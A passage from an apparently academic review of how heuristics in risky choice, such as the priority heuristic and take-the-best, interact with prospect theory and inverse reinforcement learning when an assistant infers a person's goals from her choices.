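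The heuristic fails badly when one gamble is much better than the other. One of the random problems offered a 74 per cent chance of 88 points or an 86 per cent chance of 19. The chances of getting nothing differ by 12 percentage points, so the heuristic picks the 19 points, but most people chose the 88. In another 450 problems, the heuristic predicted better than its rivals when the two expected values were close, but only slightly better than chance when one was several times the other. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore present it as a model of difficult choices only.

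### What majorities hide

A model that predicts what most people choose may still predict any one person's choices poorly, which matters for an assistant that has to infer that person's goals. For example, if 60 per cent of people choose the first option in every problem, a rule that always picks the first option predicts every majority choice correctly but only 60 per cent of individual choices.

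In *Cognitive models of risky choice*, Glöckner and Pachur (2012) fitted prospect theory to each person's choices in two sessions a week apart, and found that the parameters correlated over time. They also found that the theory with individual parameters predicted people's choices better than the heuristics did, and better than a version with the same parameters for everyone. The heuristics had no adjustable parts, so some of their disadvantage comes from treating everyone alike. To defend the heuristics, someone would have to specify how people's thresholds or orders differ, and measure the differences.

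Majorities also complicate the most striking evidence for the priority heuristic. In 1969, Tversky offered people pairs of these five gambles:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 29% |
| B | $4.75 | 33% |
| C | $4.50 | 38% |
| D | $4.25 | 42% |
| E | $4.00 | 46% |

Majorities preferred A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but also E to A. The heuristic produces the same circle. The chances of winning in neighbouring gambles differ by less than 10 percentage points, so a person using the heuristic picks the gamble with the bigger prize. Between A and E the difference is 17 points, so the person picks the one with the better chance. A person with such preferences has no fixed values for the gambles, so any reward function over the gambles would be wrong about at least one pair.

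But a group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The percentages that Brandstätter and colleagues reprint from Tversky's experiment would also fit people with consistent but different rankings. Birnbaum (2010) looked for the cycles that a specific rule of this type implies, and the data did not confirm them.

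Birnbaum also tested the whole family of rules in which people compare gambles on one attribute at a time and move on to the next if the difference is too small. Under such a rule, two differences that are each too small to decide a choice cannot decide it together. People's choices in the experiments systematically violated this and two other consequences of such rules, as Birnbaum had predicted from a model in which people combine the attributes.

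One of Birnbaum's earlier examples is awkward for almost everybody. People choose an urn and then draw a marble from it:

| | Marbles and prizes |
|---|---|
| Urn A | 85 pay $100, 10 pay $50, 5 pay $50 |
| Urn B | 85 pay $100, 10 pay $100, 5 pay $7 |

In this form, 63 per cent chose urn B. When the same people saw marbles with equal prizes grouped together, so that A had 15 marbles paying $50 and B had 95 paying $100, only 20 per cent chose B. The priority heuristic picks A both times, because the worst prizes are $50 and $7, so it wrongly predicts the majority choice in the first version. A utility function over money cannot explain the reversal either, because the chances of winning each amount are the same in both versions. An inverse planner would need to know how the experimenter had grouped the marbles.

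Brandstätter and colleagues replied to Birnbaum in *Postscript* (2008) that nobody should expect one heuristic to account for all choices. In their view, people first look for an option they can choose without any conflict, for example because the gambles are nearly alike in one respect and clearly different in another. They use the priority heuristic only if that fails. This fits the idea of a toolbox but also makes it hard to refute, since any failed prediction could mean that the person had used a different heuristic. *Postscript* concedes that specifying which conditions trigger which heuristic is "the task ahead", and adds that prospect theory and its relatives similarly need to specify which parameters apply when.

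### Watching people look things up

The priority heuristic describes a sequence of steps, so researchers can test it against the order in which people look up information, as well as against their choices. In the usual method, a computer screen hides each prize and probability behind a box, and the participant clicks on a box to see inside. Someone who works out the value of each gamble should go from a prize to its probability, while someone using the heuristic should go from one gamble to the other to compare the same feature, such as the worst outcome.

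*Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen, 2008) found that the heuristic captured some of the variation in attention to outcomes but not the frequent moves between outcomes and their probabilities. Of the paper's 28 tests, 11 came out in the direction the heuristic implies, 3 came out in the opposite direction, and 14 were not significant.

Brandstätter and colleagues disputed how to read those moves. Johnson and colleagues had divided the number of moves within a gamble by the number across gambles, and had taken a ratio above 1 as evidence that people evaluate each gamble separately. But a person who does so makes four moves within a gamble for each move across gambles, a ratio of 4, while a person who compares across gambles makes two for every four, a ratio of 0.5. A group with equal numbers of both would average 2.25, even though only half of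 its members evaluate each gamble separately. The argument is right about the average of the ratios, but it depends on averaging them. Adding up the moves of one person of each type instead gives six within gambles and five across, a ratio of 1.2.

*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig, Gigerenzer and Brandstätter, 2013) compared the heuristic directly with a model in which people weigh and sum everything. All but Pachur had a stake in the heuristic. In the first experiment, 40 students chose between gambles with similar expected values. The heuristic predicted 62.6 per cent of their individual choices, and prospect theory with borrowed parameters predicted 58.9 per cent. The order in which people opened the boxes was also closer to the heuristic, but only modestly, and in some respects it was close to random clicking.

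How often people opened each box fitted neither model. The heuristic predicts that people will open more boxes when it needs more steps, but they opened slightly fewer, averaging 13.2, 12.8 and 11.9 for one, two and three steps. They looked most at the largest outcomes, although rules that give those outcomes priority predicted choices no better than chance. Pachur and colleagues found that people reopened boxes more when the two gambles' outcomes were dissimilar, and suggest that different numbers are harder to remember than similar ones. If so, an observer cannot treat attention as a direct measure of what someone cares about.

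Screen layout may also matter. In several earlier experiments, including the one by Johnson and colleagues, a line separated the gambles or a frame grouped each prize with its probability, and people searched within gambles much more. Verbal reports tend to show more comparison across gambles than eye movements do, and eye movements show more than mouse clicks.

In their second experiment, Pachur and colleagues tested whether people change strategy depending on how difficult the choice is. They gave 40 students 48 problems on which the heuristic and prospect theory predicted different choices. In the easy problems, one gamble had five to six times the expected value of the other, and in the hard ones the expected values were about equal.

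| | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 24.5% | 74.9% |
| Hard problems | 61.7% | 37.9% |

Pachur and colleagues take this as a sign that people weigh prizes against probabilities when a choice is easy and use something like the priority heuristic when it is hard. But a single utility function could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone scores each gamble by multiplying the square root of the prize by its probability. A 50 per cent chance of 40 and a 20 per cent chance of 100 have equal expected values but score 3.2 and 2, so this person takes the safer gamble, as the heuristic does. If the safer gamble is instead a 40 per cent chance of 10, its score is only 1.3, and the person takes the chance of 100, against the heuristic, without having changed strategy.

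The researchers used published parameters for prospect theory and did not fit it to these students, so the choices alone cannot rule out this explanation. The search data favour a change of strategy, because people compared more across gambles in the hard problems. But the difference was small, and people opened the same boxes most often in both easy and hard problems.

### Toolboxes against prospect theory

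Comparing one heuristic with prospect theory is an unfair test of the claim that people use several. But a model that can draw on many rules may overfit, as regression did in the 1999 contest.

Most earlier tests of whole toolboxes went against them. Georgalos and Nabil report that Stahl (2018) recommended forecasting with expected utility theory rather than an overfitted toolbox, even to someone who believes the theory is false. Mohnert and colleagues (2019) tested a model in which people select rules to suit each problem, and it predicted choices better than any single strategy but worse than prospect theory. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) found only a slight and statistically insignificant rise in the use of heuristics under time pressure, which they attributed to people choosing more noisily.

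Georgalos and Nabil argue that the estimation method caused some of the trouble, because it tends to produce extreme values when each person has made few choices. They reanalysed data from several experiments with Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to many possible values. They allowed each person a toolbox of two to five heuristics from a set of eleven, and compared this model with four versions of prospect theory.

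The toolbox described between 2 and 67 per cent of people better, depending on the experiment. This share rose with task complexity, measured by an index of features such as the number of options and the format of the probabilities. Most toolbox users had three or four rules, but fewer when the task was more complex. The most common rules protect against bad results. One is to choose the gamble with the best worst outcome, and another is to choose the gamble whose worst outcome is least likely. These are the first two steps of the priority heuristic without their thresholds. Few people chose only by the biggest prize.

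This is the best evidence so far that toolboxes explain some risky choices, and it fits the older finding that people simplify when a task gets harder. But it sorts people by which of two models describes them better, and the toolbox model may describe someone better even if they follow none of its rules. People who do use heuristics may also be misclassified, since Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017) show in *How the twain can meet* that prospect theory can imitate some heuristics when fitted to the choices those heuristics produce.

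### Models trained on millions of choices

Machine learning can measure how predictable people's choices are without first settling on a theory of how they choose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a large language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Their model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. This is not evidence against heuristics in particular, because a network can predict a choice without containing a readable account of how the person made it.

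In an analysis from the same work that bears more directly on heuristics, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of different reliability. One explanation, generated by a language model, was that they counted the favourable ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties, which combines tallying with an element of take-the-best. Binz and colleagues then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In these, people had sided with a more reliable expert even though the other product had more favourable ratings. A model that blended the two rules instead of applying them in sequence predicted the choices about as well as Centaur. People therefore seemed to consider the number of favourable ratings and the experts' reliability together, which is closer to weighing the evidence than either heuristic is.

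Critics doubt that we can learn anything about how people think from Centaur. Bowers and colleagues (2025) point out that it can recall strings of digits far longer than any person could hold in mind, so it evidently does not produce its answers as people do. The objection matters less if Centaur serves only as a benchmark, because a simple rule that predicts as well as a network trained on millions of choices has probably left little of the behaviour unexplained, however the network makes its predictions.

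An observer should therefore give heuristics more or less weight depending on the task. When a question has a right answer and people must pay for information or gather it in a hurry, many of them probably stop early, so a model that assumes they used all of it will often be wrong. When people choose between two simple gambles described in full, prospect theory fitted to the individual is probably the better model, and no single heuristic has held up as a general account. Mixtures of simple rules become more plausible as gambles become more complicated, but researchers cannot yet predict which rule a given person will use. Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks that show the relevant numbers on a screen, so it gives little direct guidance about how someone chooses a lunch or a career.

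## When does treating departures from the optimum as noise misread a person?

The noisy-optimal model works well for people who sometimes pick the wrong option by accident. If the accidents favour no particular feature, they roughly cancel out over many choices, and an observer who uses the model will infer something close to what the person values. But someone who follows a heuristic makes the same mistake every time the same choice comes up, and an observer who expects only accidents will take the repetition as a sign that the person meant to choose that option.

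### A tenant who decides on the first difference

Suppose a tenant values three features of a flat at one point each: a location near her work, a balcony and a quiet street. But when she compares two flats, she checks the features in that order and takes the flat that has the first feature on which they differ, as in the take-the-best heuristic.

With three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of flat and 28 possible pairs. In 21 pairs, she takes the flat that is worth more to her. In six, the flats are worth the same, and her rule breaks the tie. In the remaining pair, she mistakenly chooses a flat near work with no balcony and a noisy street (the near flat, worth one point) over a distant one with a balcony and a quiet street (the pleasant flat, worth two).

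An observer watches her choose once from each pair and fits the noisy-optimal model. The observer assumes that a flat's score is the sum of the weights of its features, with w₁ for location, w₂ for the balcony and w₃ for quiet:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

This is the earlier formula for the case of two options, with β absorbed into the weights, so larger weights also mean more reliable choices. The tenant never wavers, so any weights that rank the pairs as she does will fit better the larger they are. No set of weights is therefore best, but one ratio is. When the weights are large, almost all the remaining misfit comes from the pairs with the closest scores, and three gaps set the limit:

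- w₃, between flats that differ only in quiet
- w₂ − w₃, between a flat with a balcony and an otherwise identical one with a quiet street instead
- w₁ − w₂ − w₃, between the near flat and the pleasant flat

For a given total weight, the smallest gap is largest when all three gaps are equal. If each gap is 1, then w₃ is 1, w₂ is 2 and w₁ is 4. The fit therefore pushes the weights towards the ratio 4:2:1, and the observer concludes that the tenant cares four times as much about location as about quiet. These weights are noncompensatory and reproduce all 28 choices, although the tenant actually values any two features together more than the third.

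Watching her for longer makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. If the three weights must be equal, the model fits best with each at about 2.7, which gives all 28 choices together a probability of about 1 in 2,600. Much of this low probability comes from the six ties, which the model treats as coin tosses, and most of the rest comes from her one mistake. Large weights in the ratio 4:2:1 give the same choices a probability close to 1. An observer who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would favour the wrong one by about 2,600 to one after seeing each pair once, and by more than six million to one after seeing each pair twice.

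An assistant that chose flats by the inferred weights would do exactly what she does, so it would fail her on only one pair in 28 if all the pairs came up equally often. But suppose the flats near her work are all on noisy streets and have no balconies, while the distant ones are quiet and have balconies. The assistant would then face that one pair nearly every time, and it would pick the near flat, which gets her one point, over the distant flat, which would get her two. Tossing a coin would get her 1.5 on average. She would have chosen just as badly herself, so comparing the assistant's choices with her own would not reveal the problem.

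The inferred weights also depend on which pairs the observer sees. In 16 of the 28 pairs, only one flat is near work, so the tenant chooses it without considering the balcony or the street. An observer who saw only those pairs would infer weights close to 1:0:0 and conclude that she doesn't care about balconies or quiet. A noisy-optimal tenant who valued all three features equally would show that she cares about both in the same 16 pairs, for example by usually choosing a quiet flat with a balcony over one that is only near work.

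In *How the twain can meet*, Pachur and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Johnson and Meyer in which the weights fitted to real people's choices shifted in this way. People chose among options with varying numbers of attributes. As the number of attributes rose, more people eliminated options one attribute at a time, according to their verbal reports and information searches. Johnson and Meyer fitted logit models, which have the same form as the observer's model above, and found that the weights became more polarised. An observer who read the weights as values would have concluded that longer descriptions made people care more about a few attributes and less about the rest. The verbal reports and search records suggest instead that people had simplified how they chose.

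### Which errors the noisy-optimal model tolerates

The tenant is one invented case, and it would be useful to know in general which departures from the optimum mislead an observer. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this mathematically. They suppose that a person with the true reward function R\* behaves according to a planner g, while the observer assumes a planner f. Given unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function R' that would explain the behaviour if f were correct:

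f(R') = g(R\*)

The assumed planner is robust to the real one if every such R' is close enough to R\*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The noisy-optimal model meets the weaker standard, recovering the right optimal policies, exactly when the actions the person is most likely to take in each situation are the optimal ones. It doesn't matter how often the person errs or whether costlier errors are rarer. If someone picked the better of two flats only 51 per cent of the time, for whatever reason, the observer would still correctly infer which was better. A person can therefore use a crude heuristic and still be read correctly, as long as the heuristic usually points to the best option. The tenant's rule, for example,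 would cause no trouble if one flat dominated the other in every pair.

She meets the condition on 21 of the full set of pairs. She fails it when she takes the near flat over the pleasant one. She also fails it on the six ties. The condition requires the most likely actions to be exactly the optimal ones, but in a tie both flats are optimal and she takes only one. An assistant that copied her choice in a tie would do her no harm at first. But the observer has inferred that one of two equally good flats is better, so the assistant might pay a higher rent to get it.

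The result also assumes that the person takes every action with some positive probability, which the tenant does not. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action missing from the data as unlikely rather than impossible. To satisfy the assumption anyway, suppose that the tenant takes the other flat by mistake in one choice out of a hundred.

The stronger standard matters when an assistant cannot do everything right and has to decide which mistakes to accept. It is much harder to meet, because the model recovers the full ranking of policies only if the person really is noisy-optimal at some value of β. The observer doesn't need to know that value, since a wrong β multiplies all the inferred values by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

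The tenant fails this test even on pairs where she usually chooses correctly. A noisy-optimal tenant would slip less often when more was at stake, but this one slips once in a hundred choices whether the flats differ by one point or by three. If β is 1, odds of 99 to 1 imply a difference in value of about 4.6, so an observer who considers each pair separately will infer 4.6 every time. Suppose an assistant has to accept either one mistake between a flat with all three features and a flat with none, or two mistakes between flats that differ only in having a balcony. She loses three points from the single mistake and two from the pair. The observer's estimates of these losses are 4.6 and 9.2, so an assistant that relies on them will accept the single mistake, which is worse for her.

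An observer who assumed the scores were sums of feature weights would avoid this error, because the flat with everything would then have the largest lead. But the additive scores also produced the ratio 4:2:1, so the observer would still make the other error.

Skalse and Abate also find that a model assuming people choose perfectly tolerates no misspecification. Allowing for noise is therefore an improvement, even when the noise has the wrong form.

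A person can also depart from the optimum because she expects to make mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. Missing a connection would make the second route slower, so a traveller who knows that she makes mistakes may sensibly take the direct train. The noisy-optimal model values each action as if the person will choose perfectly afterwards, so it rates the route with changes higher. If she usually takes the direct train, an observer using the model will infer that she dislikes changing trains. A rival model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people prefer plans that leave room for randomness in their own actions, which roughly captures the traveller's reasoning. By the stronger standard, though, it is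 as strict as the noisy-optimal model, since the only error it tolerates is a wrong estimate of how much weight the person gives to randomness.

### When the environment changes

An assistant is most useful if it can apply what it has learned to situations it hasn't seen. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate distinguish several ways in which the environment can change. One of them, a change in the situations the person starts from, is harmless if the observer has found the right optimal policies, because an optimal policy specifies the best action in every situation. For the tenant, this change would mean that some pairs of flats came up more often. But the observer has the wrong answer for the choice between the near flat and the pleasant flat, so if that pair comes up more often, a small loss can become a large one.

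Even with a perfectly accurate model of a person, an observer can infer a reward function that gives the wrong advice once actions start to have different consequences. Suppose a letting agent offers a tenant a flat in a certain block, and the tenant is equally likely to get a sunny one or a dark one. Her choices can reveal that the offer is worth two points to her on average, but no amount of data from this situation can reveal whether the sunny and dark flats are worth two points each, or four and zero. If the agent later has only dark flats left, she should take the offer under the first reward function but has no reason to under the second.

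An observer can avoid some of this ambiguity by considering only certain kinds of reward function. If the value of a flat depends only on location, balcony and street, and not on sunlight, the observer can also learn something from every choice about flats the tenant has never seen. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions may remove some of their negative results.

The restriction does not help with the tenant's rule, and the wrong weights can do more harm in the new situation than in the old one. Suppose the assistant must choose between a flat that is certain to be on a quiet street and an application that has a 30 per cent chance of securing a flat near work, and the options are otherwise equal. By the inferred weights, the application is worth 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, and the quiet flat is worth 1, so the assistant applies. By her real values, a flat near work is also worth only 1, so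 the application is worth 0.3 and the assistant should have taken the quiet flat. The assistant relied on the fitted weights even though her rule for comparing two known flats gave the observer no evidence about how she would make this choice.

### How large the errors can be

A yes-or-no standard treats a trivial misreading and a disastrous one alike, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions. They can't just subtract one from the other, because multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers enormously but doesn't change the person's preferences among policies. Two sets of tiny rewards can also be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

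They first remove the parts of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then scale what remains to the same length, and take half the distance between the results. If θ is the angle between the two scaled reward functions, this gives

distance = sin(θ/2)

A distance of 0 means the reward functions rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite order. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that such measures put upper and lower limits on how much a person could lose in the worst case if a machine pursued the wrong reward function.

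Suppose the tenant can choose from all eight flats at once. The angle between equal weights and weights of 4, 2 and 1 is then 28 degrees, and the distance is 0.24. An assistant that used the wrong weights would still pick the flat with all three features. The error would matter only once that flat was gone, and then only for some of the remaining flats.

Skalse and Abate then ask how far apart the true and inferred reward functions can be when the observer's model is slightly wrong, beginning with small differences in behaviour. In any model where small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, such as the noisy-optimal model, two reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour while ranking policies in almost exactly opposite orders. This happens when the person is nearly indifferent. Someone who chooses one of two flats 50.1 per cent of the time seems to prefer it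 slightly, but an observer who measures 49.9 per cent will infer the opposite preference.

With β equal to 1, those percentages correspond to a difference in value of only 0.004, so a person who chose this way would lose almost nothing if an assistant got the order wrong. The distance measure doesn't show how small this loss is, because it scales every reward function to the same length. The result would be more worrying for someone who cared a great deal but chose almost at random, since a small error in measuring her behaviour could then cause her a large loss.

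The next two results concern facts about the person's situation that an observer can easily get slightly wrong. One is the discount factor, which sets how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one. Suppose an observer thinks the tenant's monthly discount factor is 0.9, and considers a strange reward function in which she gains 900 points when she moves into a furnished flat and loses 1,000 a month later. The loss counts as 0.9 × 1,000, or 900, so the two terms cancel. The observer could add them to any reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts, so it would fit the data just as well. But if her real discount factor is 0.91, the terms add up to 900 − 910, or −10. No flat is worth more than three points to her, so an assistant using a reward function with these terms and the correct discount factor would avoid furnished flats altogether.

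With larger numbers, a smaller error in the discount factor would do the same damage. A theorem covering nearly all models with ordinary discounting builds on this idea. It shows that however close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, an observer cannot guarantee an error of less than 0.5 in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions at that distance as nearly orthogonal, although by their own formula the angle is 60 degrees. The same limit applies to errors about the consequences of actions. For example, a reward function could give 1,000 points for a sunny flat and take away 1,000 for a dark one. The expected reward is zero if the two are equally likely, but 20 points if the chance of a sunny flat is 51 per cent.

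The results are correct but describe worst cases. The reward functions in these examples contain huge terms that happen to cancel, and an observer who preferred simple explanations would probably never infer such a function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could remove the problem, but they point out that the observer must then be sure the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. They also leave open whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about short delays. Many behavioural scientists think this model describes people better.

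Other researchers have found large errors without such unusual reward functions. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested inference with many models of human bias and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied observers who were mistaken about which options the person was choosing from, and found that the consequences were sometimes catastrophic. An observer could easily make this mistake about someone who satisfices, because a tenant who takes the second flat she sees has not rejected the eight others on the agent's list that she never saw.

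Omitting something the person cares about can be even worse. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that, under certain assumptions, a machine can end up with an arbitrarily bad policy if its reward function includes only some of the features that matter. The observer who saw only pairs that differed in location, and inferred weights of 1, 0 and 0, would have made this kind of omission.

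### When prospect theory meets a rule

An observer could try to avoid these errors by replacing the noisy-optimal model with one that allows for known biases. Cumulative prospect theory is the obvious candidate for choices between gambles. To test what happens when the person is using a heuristic, Pachur and colleagues fitted the theory to simulated choices from five such rules, so they knew exactly how each choice was made.

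Three of the five rules compare outcomes or probabilities in a single step. Minimax takes the gamble with the better worst outcome, maximax takes the one with the better best outcome, and the least-likely rule takes the one whose worst outcome is less probable. The fourth, the most-likely rule, finds each gamble's most probable outcome and takes the gamble where that outcome is better. The fifth is the priority heuristic. The researchers ran all five on three sets of 180 problems, with two, three or five outcomes per gamble. Each set contained equal numbers of problems about gains, about losses and about both, and the gambles in each problem had similar expected values.

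The theory matched between 57 and 95 per cent of the simulated choices, when guessing would have matched half. To see how it did so, it helps to look at its curve for probabilities, which in this version is

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

In a gamble with two possible gains, w(p) is the weight of the larger gain, which has probability p, and the smaller gain gets the rest. If γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. A γ close to 0 flattens the curve, so that differences in probability hardly matter, and δ moves the whole curve up or down. The last two columns of this table follow from the average estimates of γ and δ for gains in the two-outcome problems:

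| Rule | Choices matched | Weight of a 10% chance | Weight of a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 91% | 3% | 5% |
| Maximax | 95% | 79% | 86% |
| Priority heuristic | 73% | 3% | 7% |
| Least-likely | 63% | 28% | 95% |
| Most-likely | 59% | 17% | 93% |

(The printed estimates for five-outcome gambles are the same as those for another set of problems, which looks like a mistake, so they are best left aside.)

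A simulated person who uses minimax ignores probabilities. The theory has no setting for this, so it represents her as treating a 90 per cent chance of the larger gain as if it were 5 per cent. A person who uses maximax also ignores probabilities, but the theory represents her as an extreme optimist. The least-likely rule causes a misreading of value instead. A person who uses it never compares amounts of money, but the theory fits her choices with a value curve so flat that a gain of 100 is worth only about 10 per cent more than a gain of 10. An observer would misread that curve as a sign that she barely cares how much she wins.

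Some rules are easier to imitate than others because the theory gives each outcome a weight that depends on its rank from best to worst. Minimax choices always depend on the worst outcome and maximax choices on the best, so an extreme curve can imitate either rule by putting nearly all the weight on that outcome. The most-likely rule uses the most probable outcome, which may be the best in one problem and the worst in the next, so no single curve can imitate it. Widening the range of allowed parameters improved the fit considerably in only a few cases.

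A theory can fit a person's choices well without showing what an assistant should do for her. When fitted to choices made by minimax, the theory gives a 1 per cent chance of a loss a weight of 74 per cent. An assistant using that weight would pay more than 70 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 1. A person following minimax would also buy the insurance, at any price below 100, so the theory predicts her choice correctly. But the fitted curve is the same whether she ignored the probabilities because comparing them was tiresome or because she dreads the worst outcome. In the first case she would be glad of an assistant that took the probabilities into account, but in the second she would not.

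### Parameters that move with the environment

Pachur and colleagues show that the fitted parameters can change a great deal from one set of problems to another even when a person's rule stays fixed, so they need not describe lasting features of her. They built three sets of problems in which the priority heuristic's first comparison, between outcomes, settled 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the choices, and its second, between probabilities, settled the rest. The estimates of γ were 0.30, 0.49 and 0.94 respectively. An observer with the first set would conclude that the person barely responded to differences in probability, and one with the last set would conclude that she judged them almost perfectly.

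The theory matched 85 per cent of the choices in the first set and 80 per cent in the last, but only 71 per cent in the middle one, where the two comparisons decided equally many choices. With a single set of parameters, the theory could approximate either comparison but had trouble with an even mixture of the two. An observer may therefore get a better fit from a narrow range of problems than from a varied one, and be more confident in parameters that will not carry over to other problems.

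The estimates for the most-likely rule changed even more. In the original problems, the size of an outcome was unrelated to its probability. Outside the laboratory, large gains and losses are usually less likely than small ones, so the researchers added problems with this pattern. The estimate of δ for gains implied a weight of 63 per cent for an even chance of the larger gain in the original two-outcome problems, but only 21 per cent in the more realistic ones. By these estimates, the simulated person went from mildly favouring risk to strongly avoiding it, although she followed the same rule throughout. The estimates changed because the most probable outcome, the only one the rule takes into account, was now nearly always the smaller gain.

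The theory also matched the rule better in these problems, at 95 per cent instead of 59, so an observer who judged the model by its fit would have had good reason to trust it. An assistant that used the result to manage the person's savings would avoid risks on her behalf because of a preference that came from how the experimenters had paired prizes with probabilities.

Something similar may happen when researchers compare groups. Some studies have found that women are less sensitive than men to differences in probability, as measured by γ. Pachur and colleagues suggest that the two groups may be using different heuristics. They also acknowledge a more general drawback of their approach. Deriving a person's utility scale from her choices requires assuming that the choices obey certain axioms, and some heuristics violate them. If people choose by such heuristics, conclusions about their utilities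 may not be justified.

### Using the distortion as a fingerprint

Pachur and colleagues argue that prospect theory can still be useful for studying people who follow rules, because each rule distorts the parameters in its own way and an observer can use the pattern to detect the rule. For example, a flat curve with very low weights for gains and very high weights for losses suggests minimax. On this view, it is a mistake to read the parameters as tastes, because they measure how someone processes information.

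In one experiment, 80 students each stated how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then made 44 choices between medicines that might cause these side effects and 44 choices between gambles in which they might lose the corresponding amounts of money. The stakes in the two tasks were therefore equal by each student's own valuation.

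The fitted parameters nevertheless differed. A 10 per cent chance of a bad outcome got a weight of about 37 per cent when the outcome was a loss of money, and about 69 per cent when it was a side effect. Read as a taste, this suggests that people are far more afraid of medical risks. But the medical pattern resembled the one for minimax, so the researchers tested that rule directly against a strategy of choosing by expected value:

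| Best description of the student | Money | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 91% | 51% |
| Minimax | 5% | 36% |
| Guessing | 4% | 13% |

The fingerprint had led the researchers to a rule they could test. An earlier study of how people looked up information supports the result, since participants paid less attention to probabilities when the choice was medical. The evidence for minimax in particular is weaker because it was the only rule in the test that ignores probabilities, so students who ignored them in some other way would probably have been classified as using minimax too. The expected-value strategy still fitted half of the students better, so no single account of the medical choices would have suited everyone.

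Noise limits the method more severely. The researchers simulated the five rules again, reversed some of the choices at random, and checked whether the closest fingerprint still belonged to the right rule. The method always identified the right rule when no choices were reversed, and did so at least 87 per cent of the time for every rule when 9 of 180 were reversed. With 15 reversed, it identified minimax only 36 per cent of the time and almost always mistook maximax for the most-likely rule. Real people are much less consistent than these simulated choosers. In the experiment with hard problems described earlier, the priority heuristic failed to predict more than a third of individual choices, although some of those people were probably following a different rule.

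An observer does much better by testing the rules directly than by relying on fitted parameters. Pachur and colleagues compared the simulated choices with the predictions of each rule and of prospect theory, and identified every rule perfectly even with 60 of the 180 choices reversed. With 76 reversed, they still identified each rule at least about 80 per cent of the time. But their candidates included the rule that had produced the choices, and an observer of real people can't be sure that theirs will.

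The students in the medical study had also said what avoiding each side effect was worth to them before they made any choices, so the researchers could hold those values fixed while they looked for the rule. An observer usually lacks this information and has to infer both the values and the rule from the choices.

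## Can a person's heuristic and goal be inferred together?

The obvious fix is to infer the rule people use along with what they want, instead of assuming they are noisily optimal. The observer then looks for a planner (the rule) and a reward function (the goal) that together produce the person's policy. Behaviour alone can never identify a single such pair, so every method that returns an answer adds an assumption about how people choose. The methods differ mainly in what they assume and in how badly they fail when the assumption is wrong.

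### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that complete knowledge of a person's policy does not rule out any reward function. Their proof defines a planner that returns the person's policy whatever reward function it receives. Paired with any reward function, this planner fits all her behaviour perfectly.

Suppose a woman buys burgers on dry days and goes to the canteen on wet ones. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that would fit her behaviour, or anyone's:

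- The indifferent pair gives every action a reward of zero. Her planner is a fixed instruction to buy burgers when it is dry and go to the canteen when it is wet.
- The greedy pair gives one point to whatever she does in each situation and nothing to the alternatives. Her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The anti-greedy pair takes away one point for whatever she does. Her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

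An assistant that adopted the indifferent pair would have no reason to help her. With the greedy pair, it would copy her habits, including her mistakes, and with the anti-greedy pair, it would try to stop her from doing anything she normally does.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when too many fit, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the woman's policy takes 1,000 lines. Running that planner on that reward function produces her policy, so a program for her policy needs at most a few more lines. A few further lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, for example by adding that every reward is zero. All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair.

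Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If one planner and reward function describe the woman well, an observer can reverse both, so that she wants the opposite and picks whatever serves that goal worst. The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly longer.

These proofs assume a programming language in which such small operations are short. They also show only that the bad pairs are about as simple as the best one, not that the true pair is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complicated, but they do not prove it. Their argument is that a realistic account of a person has to include how far each choice falls short of what she wants. It might have to specify how much an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects the price she will pay for wine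 less. Her policy does not contain this information, so a program for the true pair would need extra lines to supply it. This argument is plausible, but the reversed pair would be a problem even if the true one were very simple.

An observer therefore needs a belief that does not come from observation alone, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because we judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree.

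### What a toolbox rules out
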